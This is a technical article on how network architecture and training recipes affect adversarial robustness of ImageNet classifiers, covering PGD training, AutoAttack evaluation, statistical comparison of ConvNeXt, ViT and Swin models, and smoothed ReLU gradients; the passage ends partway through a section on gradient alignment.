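# Network architecture choices that improve adversarial training of ImageNet classifiers

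## What adversarial training is and which parts of a network can be changed

Adversarial training makes an image classifier more resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. During training, an algorithm alters each image to increase the network's error, and the network learns from the altered copy instead of the original. Researchers developed the method mostly on small images, such as the 32×32-pixel images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, is harder and takes more computation. On ImageNet, the network's design can change the result by several percentage points even when its size stays the same.

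### A label that flips

A computer stores each pixel of a colour photograph as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a photograph 224 pixels on each side is a list of 150,528 numbers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the numbers of an ImageNet photograph of a panda by the smallest step this format can record, some up and some down. GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, then gave the photograph a different label. The caption in a later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), gives the change as "panda" to "gibbon".

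The usual perturbation budget on ImageNet today is four of those steps. Researchers write it as 4/255 because their programs rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1. A red value of 120 may become anything from 116 to 124. A person will hardly notice changes this small, but they ruin an ordinary network's accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public ranking of robust models, lists a normally trained ResNet-50 that labels 76.52% of unmodified test photographs correctly, but 0.00% under attack at 4/255.

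Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such tiny changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs. If a network were just a weighted sum of its 150,528 inputs, with every weight of magnitude 0.01, shifting each input by 4/255 in the direction that raises the sum would increase it by about 24. Shifting each input by the same amount in a random direction would typically change the sum by only about 0.06, because the shifts would mostly cancel. This also explains why ordinary random noise does so little harm. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same accumulation to happen.

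A budget needs a rule for measuring the size of a change. The perturbation, written δ, is the list of changes to the colour values. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, its ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) used budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1.

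These budgets allow different kinds of change. Moving every colour value by the full 4/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 6 and an ℓ1 norm of about 2,360, far over both of the other limits. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 75 can change 75 colour values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. A network that resists one kind of change may therefore not resist another. Singh and colleagues trained their networks only against ℓ∞ perturbations and used ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations to test them on unseen norms.

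### One training iteration

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training into a single expression:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image drawn from the data D, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights, and L is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The inner problem is to find the perturbation δ within the budget ε that gives the highest loss for the current weights. The outer problem is to find the weights that minimize this worst-case loss on average. Ordinary training is the same problem with δ held at zero.

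Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one update:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇L has one entry for each colour value, and the sign of that entry determines whether the algorithm raises or lowers the value to increase the loss. The step size α sets how large the change is. Clipping then cuts any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. PGD-k performs this update k times.

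A full iteration on a batch of photographs runs as follows.

1. In the inner step, the algorithm freezes the weights and draws a random starting perturbation inside the budget. It passes the perturbed image forward through the network to get the loss, passes gradients backward to the colour values, and applies the update, k times over.
2. In the outer step, it freezes the perturbation instead. It passes the perturbed image forward once more, passes gradients backward to the weights, and moves the weights slightly so as to lower the loss. Then it discards the perturbation and takes the next batch.

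With a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 5/255, a colour value that starts 2/255 above its original and has a positive gradient moves to 7/255 above it, and clipping brings it back to 4/255 above. A value that starts 3/255 below its original and also has a positive gradient ends 2/255 above it, which is within the budget.

The outer step needs justification because it treats the perturbation as a constant when updating the weights, even though the perturbation depends on them. Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at a true maximiser of the inner problem gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. But the theorem assumes a continuously differentiable function, and networks built on ReLU, the standard activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, don't satisfy this assumption. PGD also finds only approximate maximisers.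 The justification is therefore empirical, based on experiments by Mądry and colleagues in which the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

### Why one attack step is common on ImageNet

Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass, about as much computation as a weight update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore estimates that training with PGD-k takes roughly k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. With the seven attack steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, it takes about eight times as much. This had kept most laboratories from using adversarial training on ImageNet. The two earlier efforts that Shafahi and colleagues cite ran on 53 and 128 data-centre GPUs.

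Generating adversarial examples with a single step takes less compute than using several, but for some years the approach had a poor reputation. The fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, starts from the unmodified image and takes one step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger values of ε, a network trained this way overfits to the narrow set of perturbations the method produces and shows no resistance to PGD.

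Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, traced much of the trouble with single-step training to where the perturbation starts. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of ε = 8/255, starting from zero gave 0.00% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts. A random start raised accuracy to 44.01%, and lengthening the step to 1.25ε raised it to 46.06%. Lengthening the step to 2ε, which forces every perturbation to the edge of the budget, returned accuracy to 0.00%. They named this sudden collapse catastrophic overfitting, and they interpreted it to mean that training perturbations have to cover the inside of the budget as well as its corners.

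With the random start, faster learning-rate schedules and smaller images early in training, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 4/255 in about 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards. It reached 55.45% accuracy on clean images and 30.18% under the same kind of PGD attack. They say single-step training is as effective as multi-step training, which slightly overstates their results. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, training with seven attack steps and the same speed-ups scored higher, at 50.69%.

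Single-step training is still attractive to anyone who wants to train dozens of network designs on ImageNet, because it saves time. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, chose it for their search through designs for this reason. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, also used PGD-1, with both budget and step size at 4/255, and put the training time at only about 1.5 times that of ordinary training. Singh and colleagues used two steps. Much of the evidence on architecture therefore comes from networks trained against a weak attack, so the strength of the attack used to test them matters even more.

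### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because an attack can fail to find adversarial examples that exist. For example, the ImageNet model of Wong and colleagues scores 30.18% under PGD but 26.24% in the RobustBench ranking, which uses a stronger test called AutoAttack.

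AutoAttack comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them for each new model:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss, with a step size that halves whenever progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search towards each of nine wrong classes, using a loss that stays the same if someone multiplies all the network's output scores by a constant.
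- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that carries the image across the boundary into a given wrong class.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all and searches at random, with up to 5,000 queries to the network.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The query-based attack is included partly to detect gradient masking, where a model looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack. For one adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50, Croce and Hein measured robust accuracies of 31.0% under APGD-CE, 27.7% under targeted APGD-DLR, 28.4% under targeted FAB and 46.8% under Square Attack. Robust accuracy against all four was 27.6%, compared with the 33.38% that the model's developers had reported. Across 49 non-random defences on several datasets, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop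 exceeded 10 percentage points. Gains from architecture are often smaller than that, so a robust accuracy is hard to interpret unless the attack is named.

### An image's path through three networks

Three families of network recur in the ImageNet experiments. All three shrink the image in a stem, pass the result through a series of similar blocks, and finish with a linear layer that scores each class.

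In a ResNet, the stem slides a 7×7 filter over the image, moving two pixels at a time, and then keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood (max-pooling). This turns a 224×224 image into a 56×56 grid with 64 numbers, called channels, at each position. Four stages of blocks follow. Each block applies a few convolutions (small filters that combine neighbouring positions) and adds the result to its input. From the second stage on, the first block of each stage halves the grid's width and height, so the last stage outputs a 7×7 grid with many channels.

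ConvNeXt is a ResNet modernised with ideas from transformers. Its stem, called a patchify stem, cuts the image into non-overlapping 4×4-pixel squares and maps each to a vector with one linear layer. This again produces a 56×56 grid, which four stages shrink to 7×7. Inside the blocks, a depthwise convolution filters each channel separately over a wider neighbourhood, and later layers mix the channels.

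A vision transformer (ViT) divides the image more coarsely, into squares of 16×16 pixels. Each square becomes a vector called a token, which gives 14×14 = 196 tokens, and this number stays the same from the first block to the last. The blocks replace convolutions with self-attention, in which every token takes in a weighted mixture of all the others, with weights computed from the tokens themselves. Information can cross the whole image within one block, whereas a ResNet needs many blocks.

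The table gives the default settings of a small model from each family. The three models have similar numbers of parameters, between about 22 and 29 million.

| Part | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stem | 7×7 convolution, max-pooling | 4×4 patches | 16×16 patches |
| Depth (blocks per stage) | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 3, 3, 9, 3 | 12, without stages |
| Width (channels per stage) | 64, 128, 256, 512 | 96, 192, 384, 768 | 384 throughout |
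| Mixing between positions | 3×3 convolution | 7×7 depthwise convolution | self-attention |
| Activation | ReLU | GELU | GELU |
| Normalisation | batch | layer | layer |

For ResNet-50, the widths are those of the 3×3 convolutions, following Peng and colleagues' definition. A designer can change nearly every row without altering the rest of the network much. For example, a designer can give a ViT a convolutional stem, which shrinks the image gradually with several small overlapping filters, or put a patchify stem on a ResNet. Using smaller patches produces more tokens. The designer can also replace ReLU with GELU, move blocks from one stage to another, use a fixed number of parameters for more blocks or wider ones, or add parts to the block, such as a unit that reweights its channels.

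### The belief that only size matters

For some years, few people working on adversarial training paid much attention to these choices. Xie and colleagues described the prevailing view in 2020: "unless making networks larger, network architectural elements would otherwise matter little". They set out to challenge it by replacing only the activation function in ResNet-50.

The view came from experiments by Mądry and colleagues, who repeatedly doubled the size of a tiny network for recognising handwritten digits. When trained against PGD, the smallest versions gave every image the same label, although they learned the task well with ordinary training. As the networks grew, the worst-case loss fell. Mądry and colleagues explained that a boundary that has to keep clear of a whole box around each training image is more complicated than one that merely separates the images, and a small network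 cannot represent it. These experiments are good evidence that size matters, but they don't show whether anything else does, because they enlarged networks of a given design and did not compare different designs at equal size. Peng and colleagues later redesigned ImageNet networks, including ResNet-50, and reported gains of 4 to 9 percentage points under AutoAttack.

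## Comparing architectures fairly

A gain of several percentage points in robust accuracy can be attributed to architecture only if nothing else differs between the two networks. Other things usually do differ, because researchers who publish a new network tend to train it with a newer recipe, such as more epochs, stronger augmentation or a better initialization. The recipe alone can change robust accuracy more than most architectural changes do.

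### What to hold constant

A network's size can be measured by the number of parameters (the weights it stores) or by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) it needs to process one image. Networks that are similar on one measure can differ on the other, and exact matches on both are rare. In the comparison that Singh and colleagues compiled, ResNet-50 has 25.0 million parameters and needs 4.1 billion operations per image. RobArch-S, a convolutional network designed for robustness, has 26.1 million parameters but needs 6.3 billion operations, about 50% more. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S need almost the same computation (4.5 and 4.6 billion operations), but ConvNeXt-T has 29% more parameters.

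The training recipe is harder to control. Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S under four recipes. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Each row keeps the recipe changes from the rows above it, and each network's design stays the same throughout.

| Training recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | Gap (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random initial weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 31.8% | 5.3 |
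| Start from an ordinarily trained network | 41.6% | 39.1% | 2.5 |
| Add heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 39.2% | 7.3 |
| Train for 300 epochs | 48.6% | 44.0% | 4.6 |

An epoch is one pass over the training set. The ordinary network in the second row was trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so this step adds training but no new data. Heavy augmentation combines several ways of altering the photographs: RandAugment distorts their colours and shapes at random, MixUp blends two of them, CutMix pastes a piece of one into another, and Random Erasing blanks out a rectangle.

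The three changes add 4.5, 4.9 and 2.1 percentage points for ConvNeXt-T, for a total of 11.5, more than the 9.2 that Peng and colleagues gained by redesigning ResNet-50. Measured differences between architectures also depend on the training recipe. ConvNeXt-T's advantage over ViT-S ranges from 2.5 to 7.3 points, because ViT-S gains a lot from the better starting point but almost nothing from heavy augmentation until training is longer. When both networks have a convolutional stem, ViT-S leads by 2.1 points in the second row and trails in the other three.

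Each ingredient's effect also depends on what it is combined with. When Singh and colleagues tried heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random initial weights, training failed altogether.

Training recipes also explain why published results for the same network can differ widely. Singh and colleagues list three adversarially trained versions of ViT-B from three research groups, with robust accuracies of 43.0%, 50.0% and 53.5%. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) raised the robust accuracy of Swin-S, a small transformer, from 48.7% to 55.6% by changing only the training settings. MixUp accounted for 5.2 of those 6.9 percentage points.

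The number of attack steps used in training matters less. For a ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues measured 46.4% robust accuracy after training with one step and 47.5% with two. In a longer run, a third step added 0.7 points. The perturbation budget in training can matter more. Liu and colleagues tested a ResNet-152 trained at 4/255 and another, with extra denoising layers, trained at 16/255. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the first scored 46.7% and the second 41.0%, but at 8/255 the second scored higher.

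A fair comparison also has to test each architecture with the same attack, perturbation budget, image resolution and images. The RobustBench ranking by Croce and colleagues standardizes much of this, and Singh and colleagues tested on its fixed set of 5,000 validation images.

Peng and colleagues controlled most of these factors in their search through designs. They kept each variant close to ResNet-50's 26 million parameters, trained all of them with the same single-step method, and tested them on all 50,000 validation images. The variants could still differ in how much computation they required.

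### When an identical recipe is unfair

Giving both networks the same training recipe removes one bias but can introduce another, because the recipe was developed for a particular kind of network. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* when they compared ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN), with DeiT-S, a ViT-S with a recipe for training on ImageNet alone. The usual ResNet recipe uses a plain gradient-descent optimiser and no strong augmentation. The DeiT recipe uses AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the update size for each weight, and the augmentations RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix.

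Each architecture did worse with the other's recipe. With the ResNet recipe, DeiT-S lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points of robust accuracy under PGD-100. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW and became very unstable with the heavy augmentation. Even the DeiT recipe failed on DeiT-S at first, giving about 4% robust accuracy under PGD-5. When Bai and colleagues gradually strengthened the augmentation over the first ten epochs, robust accuracy rose to about 44%. Someone who had stopped after one of these runs could have reported a large advantage for either architecture, depending on the run.

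The alternative is to tune each network's recipe separately, with equal effort, but equal effort is ambiguous too. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet et al., 2025) gave every combination of network and training method 140 minutes of computation for tuning, so slow networks got fewer attempts than fast ones. An equal number of attempts would have given the slow networks more computation.

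Training networks with an identical recipe measures the effect of changing only the network, which suits a small change such as a new activation function. For networks as different as ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, tuning the recipe separately for each seems the better test because it measures how good each network can get.

### How large a difference has to be

Even a perfectly controlled comparison is noisy, because it uses a limited number of test images. If a network's true robust accuracy is p and the test uses n randomly chosen images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

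$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy on 5,000 images, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 48.6% to 51.4%. The standard error is 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 0.2 points with the full validation set of 50,000.

If each of two networks had its own random sample of 5,000 images, the standard error of the difference between them would be 1.0 point, and even a lead of 2 points would be only just convincing. Testing both networks on the same images reduces this error. Some photographs are hard for every network, and a sample that happens to contain many of them lowers both scores together, so the effect mostly cancels in the difference. Only the images on which the networks disagree contribute. Let b be the share that only network A classifies correctly under attack, and c the share that only network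 B does. Then the difference in accuracy is b − c, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the networks disagree on 500 of the 5,000 images, with network A right on 275 and network B right on 225. Network A leads by 50 images, or 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.45 points. The lead is more than twice its standard error, whereas it would have equaled one standard error if the networks had been tested on separate samples. This calculation requires the results for each image, so it can't be done from the two totals alone.

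Published figures show this cancellation. Liu and colleagues tested their ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B on 1,000 random images and measured robust accuracies of 56.8% and 57.3%. Singh and colleagues report 55.8% and 56.2% for the same two networks on the 5,000 RobustBench images. Both scores are about a point lower, but the gap between the networks only shrank from 0.5 to 0.4 points.

Training also adds noise, since the initial weights, the order of the images and the starting perturbations are random. Peng and colleagues trained each of five designs three times and tested each trained network three times. Under PGD-10 at 4/255, each design's nine results had a standard deviation between 0.10 and 0.31 points. Training nine networks per design would probably have shown slightly more spread, because repeated tests of one network differ less than separately trained networks do.

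With a standard deviation of 0.3 points per network, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.4. Adding the sampling error from the example above raises this to about 0.6 points. So if someone trains each network once and tests both on 5,000 images, a lead of less than about 1.2 points could easily be due to chance. That threshold should be higher if they tried dozens of designs and reported the best one. Liu and colleagues credit weight averaging, one of their training settings, with a gain of 0.2 points, or two images out of 1,000.

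### Convolution against attention

The debate over whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks shows how much these precautions matter. Bai and colleagues objected that earlier work had compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, to ViT-B, with about 86 million, and had trained the two differently. They instead compared ResNet-50 to DeiT-S, which has about 22 million parameters, and trained both for 100 epochs against PGD-1 at 4/255, using the recipe that worked for each.

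DeiT-S was still more robust at first, with 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack against 26.4% for ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues then replaced the ReLU activations in ResNet-50 with GELU, which DeiT-S already used, and ResNet-50 also reached 35.5%. The nine-point gap had come from the activation function rather than from the difference between convolution and attention.

Later tests of the same two networks are consistent with a tie. Singh and colleagues found DeiT-S ahead by 1.0 point on 5,000 images. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) found ResNet-50 ahead by 1.1 points on 1,000 images, using only the APGD attacks from AutoAttack. Sampling error would produce differences of about this size in either direction.

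A tie between these two networks does not show that the two families are equally robust, because ResNet-50 is an old design. Croce and Hein retrained it with GELU and trained a ConvNeXt-T in the same set-up. ResNet-50 reached 36.7% and ConvNeXt-T 46.2%, although both are convolutional. A ResNet-50 with two features of ConvNeXt, the patchify stem and depthwise convolutions, reached 44.0%. Among published transformers, DeiT-S scored 35.6% on the same images and XCiT-S 41.7%, though XCiT-S contains some convolutions and was trained with a different recipe. Whether a network is convolutional is therefore a poor predictor of how robust it will be.

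Liu and colleagues made a broader comparison in their benchmark, ARES-Bench, which covers 55 models. They adversarially trained a selection of the ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin models. Swin is a transformer that computes attention within small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages, so its grid shrinks with depth, as ConvNeXt's does. Training used PGD-3 at 4/255, and the table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 images.

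| Approximate parameters | Swin | ConvNeXt | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 million | 55.6% | 54.3% | – |
| 85 million | 57.3% | 56.8% | 49.7% |
| 190 million | 62.3% | 60.1% | – |

Swin leads ConvNeXt at every size, but on 1,000 images the standard error of each gap is about 1 point even if the two networks disagree on only a tenth of the images. Only the 2.2-point lead at the largest size is distinguishable from noise, and just barely. The gaps among transformers and among convolutional networks are far larger. Swin-B is 7.6 points ahead of ViT-B, a transformer of about the same size, and ConvNeXt-S is 7.6 points ahead of ResNet-152, a somewhat larger convolutional network.

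Liu and colleagues concluded that the best networks owe their robustness to features that modern designs share (patches at the input, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers) rather than to self-attention. They inferred this from the ranking and did not test the features one at a time. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute Swin's success partly to self-attention. Peng and colleagues tested one of the features and found that fewer activation layers made ResNet-50 less robust.

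The ranked networks also differ in how they were trained. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared four of them with human judgements in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, and confirmed their published accuracies on the same 1,000 images. They note that ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule with a plain optimiser, while ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation. Training may therefore explain part of the ResNets' deficit in this benchmark. Croce and Hein's comparison is better evidence that ConvNeXt improves on ResNet, because it used a single set-up.

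Singh and colleagues give the most useful figures for networks of about 87 million parameters, because their figures cover the unseen norms. All the results below come from AutoAttack on 5,000 images. Liu and colleagues trained the Swin-B, and the other networks have convolutional stems.

| Network | Epochs | Attack steps in training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-B | 250 | 3 | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
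| Swin-B | 300 | 3 | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 250 | 2 | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B | 250 | 2 | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

The fairest comparison is between the ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B models trained with two attack steps, since the same group trained both for equally long. ConvNeXt-B leads by 1.5 points on ℓ∞ perturbations, the kind used in training both networks. The difference is probably real but small. ViT-B leads by 7.2 points on ℓ2 perturbations and by 8.7 on ℓ1. A designer who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect might reasonably prefer ViT-B, even though it comes last on the usual measure.

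Attention alone cannot explain ViT-B's advantage on the unseen norms, because Swin-B also uses attention and scores about the same as ConvNeXt-B on them. The overall layout is another possible explanation, since ViT's feature grid stays the same size throughout the network, while Swin and ConvNeXt shrink theirs in stages.

Singh and colleagues also trained a network that helps separate the effect of layout from that of attention. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has the layout of ViT-S but mixes positions with depthwise convolutions instead of attention. It has 22.3 million parameters to ViT-S's 22.1 million and needs slightly less computation. After 300 epochs with the same recipe, it reached 44.2% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, and ViT-S reached 44.0%. They were also within a point of each other on ℓ2 and ℓ1. With convolutional stems, ViT-S was 2.2 points ahead on ℓ∞.

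ConvNeXt-T, which has the staged layout, scored 48.6% on ℓ∞ under that recipe with its ordinary patchify stem. At this size, the layout seems to matter more than the choice between convolution and attention. The comparison is rough because ConvNeXt-T also has more parameters and smaller patches.

Heuillet and colleagues carried out the largest comparison, but it concerns fine-tuning, not adversarial training on ImageNet. They adapted 40 pre-trained networks to six small datasets, including flowers, aircraft and satellite photographs, with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each. They combined each network with two training losses and three ways of fine-tuning, and tested every combination on unmodified images, under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and under common corruptions such as blur, for a total of 7,200 measurements.

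With all the weights fine-tuned for 50 epochs, a convolutional network did best on every dataset. Overall, ConvNeXt-B ranked first among 80 combinations of network and loss. Two versions of CoAtNet-2, a hybrid of convolution and attention, came next, and the best pure transformer came sixth. Among the smallest networks, with 5 to 10 million parameters, hybrids did best.

The winning ConvNeXt-B was pre-trained on the much larger ImageNet-22k rather than the usual ImageNet, so part of its lead may come from the data. But convolution also does well among networks with ordinary pre-training on the usual ImageNet and the same fine-tuning loss. Among these, ConvNeXt-B ranks 10th and ViT-B 35th, while ConvNeXt-T ranks 15th and Swin-T 39th. ResNet-50 ranks only 65th, so convolutional networks differ widely here too.

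Convolutions build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which may help most when training images are scarce. The advantage also depends on how much of the network fine-tuning can change. When Heuillet and colleagues trained only the final layer, an adversarially pre-trained DeiT-S took the top two places.

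## Why gradient quality matters more in adversarial training

Ordinary training uses gradients once per iteration, to update the weights, while adversarial training also uses them to make its training images. Poor gradients can therefore harm both steps. In the inner step, which makes the images, they produce a perturbation that raises the loss less than it could, so the network trains on images that are too easy. In the outer step, which updates the weights, they move the weights in a worse direction.

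In both steps, the gradient passes backward through every activation function in the network, and each one multiplies it by its slope. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 for negative inputs to 1 for positive ones. Xie and colleagues suspected that this jump weakens adversarial training and found a way to test the idea without changing what the network computes.

### A neuron just below zero

Suppose a neuron multiplies one colour value by 10 and adds a constant. The result, called the pre-activation, is −0.05 for the unmodified image, and the loss rises whenever the neuron's output rises. An attack with a budget of 4/255 could raise the pre-activation by 0.157, to 0.107, which would raise ReLU's output from 0 to 0.107 and increase the loss. But ReLU's slope at −0.05 is zero, so the gradient is zero and the attack doesn't change the colour value. A random start helps only about a third of the time,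 when it lifts the pre-activation above zero.

Parametric Softplus is a smooth approximation of ReLU. Its formula and its slope are

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1+e^{\alpha x}\right), \qquad f'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

A larger α brings the curve closer to ReLU. Xie and colleagues used α = 10. With this value, the slope at −0.05 is about 0.38, and the gradient for the colour value is 0.38 × 10 = 3.8. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the attack takes a full step upward, as it would if the slope were 1.

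In a real network, one colour value affects many neurons, and the sign of its gradient depends on the sum of their contributions. ReLU leaves out a neuron with a pre-activation of −0.05 and counts one at +0.05 in full, although a small perturbation could swap them. Parametric Softplus gives them weights of 0.38 and 0.62. Its slope equals the average of ReLU's slope when bell-shaped (logistic) noise with a standard deviation of about 0.18 is added to the pre-activation. The gradient therefore carries some information about how the neuron behaves at nearby pre-activations, which is useful to an attack that takes one large step.

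The benefit fades quickly as the pre-activation moves away from zero. At −1, the slope is only about 0.00005. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses softened slopes to explain the decisions of trained networks, and likewise notes that these slopes mainly recover signals near the point where a neuron switches on.

### Changing only the backward pass

Xie and colleagues kept ReLU in every forward pass and used the Softplus slope only in backward passes. For any given weights and image, this changes the gradients but not the network's output. This is a form of straight-through estimation, which *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026) traces to Rosenblatt's 1957 work on single-layer perceptrons.

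They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet four times, using the Softplus slope in neither step, in each step alone, and in both. Each run used PGD-1 for 100 epochs, with plain gradient descent and no regularisation except weight decay. They tested the models against PGD-200 with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255.

| Slope in the inner step | Slope in the outer step | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-200) |
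| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | ReLU | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Softplus | ReLU | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| ReLU | Softplus | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Softplus | Softplus | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The gains of 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points add up to 4.3, close to the combined gain of 3.9, so the two steps seem to benefit more or less separately. Xie and colleagues give only one figure per setting, but the run-to-run spread that Peng and colleagues measured for similar networks suggests that chance would typically produce differences of about 0.4 points. Even the smaller gain is therefore probably real.

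Better gradients in the inner step lowered clean accuracy by half a point, as harder training images also tend to do. To check whether the attack had become stronger, Xie and colleagues ran PGD-1 against two finished networks, with and without the Softplus slope. Using the slope lowered accuracy under attack from 16.9% to 12.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but only from 48.7% to 48.0% for an adversarially trained one. The latter is a small improvement for such a weak attack, given that PGD-200 lowers the accuracy of the baseline in the table to 33.0%. It also seems small for an explanation of a 1.5-point gain, though the effect could accumulate over 100 epochs.

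Like the inner step of adversarial training, some methods for visualising networks search over the input, adjusting an image to activate a chosen neuron as much as possible. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (2024) keeps ReLU in the forward pass but gives negative inputs a positive slope in the backward pass. This makes the gradients dense where ReLU's would be mostly zeros, and the search reaches higher activations.

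Using the Softplus slope in the outer step improved both accuracies and lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59. The lower loss means the network fitted its training images better, as one would expect from better weight updates.

The same substitution helped ordinary training much less. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.0%, and its training loss fell from 1.22 to 1.18. The contrast is smaller in training loss, which fell by about 3% in ordinary training and 4% in adversarial training.

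Other kinds of ordinary training can benefit a lot. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) applied the same technique, with a different smooth slope, to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. Accuracy was about 9 points higher than with any activation function used in the normal way. On two modern networks, a Swin transformer and a version of ConvNeXt for small datasets, the best smooth slope gained only 0.1 to 0.2 points over plain ReLU. The claim that gradient quality matters more in adversarial training therefore fits well-tuned modern networks but doesn't hold in general.

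### Two attempts to buy the same gain

If ReLU's gradients are only slightly worse, more computation might make up for them. Xie and colleagues trained the ReLU network with two attack steps instead of one in the inner step. Robust accuracy rose by 0.6 points and clean accuracy fell by 0.1. The robustness gain is in the expected direction, but it is smaller than the 1.5 points from Softplus slopes and could be due to chance.

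Xie and colleagues tested whether longer training could compensate for poor gradients in the outer step by doubling training to 200 epochs. The training loss fell from 2.71 to 2.62, three quarters as much as it had with better gradients. Clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points, but robust accuracy fell by 1.8. They concluded that longer training cannot fix the gradient problem in the outer step.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because long adversarial training often lowers robust accuracy on test images while the training loss keeps falling (robust overfitting), and this recipe had little regularisation to prevent it. Singh and colleagues used heavy augmentation and gained robust accuracy by training for 300 epochs. The result also weakens the argument from training loss, since two runs with similar losses differed by several points in robust accuracy.

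### Local linearity and the strength of one step

A single attack step finds the best perturbation when the loss is linear within the ℓ∞ budget ε. A perturbation δ then changes the loss by g·δ, where g is the gradient, so the best choice is δ = ε·sign(g), which is one step of size ε from the unmodified image. If the loss is curved, the gradient at the unmodified image may no longer give the right direction by the end of the step.

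*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measures this with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a copy randomly perturbed within the budget. A value of 1 means the gradient always points the same way, and a value near 0 means the two gradients are almost unrelated.

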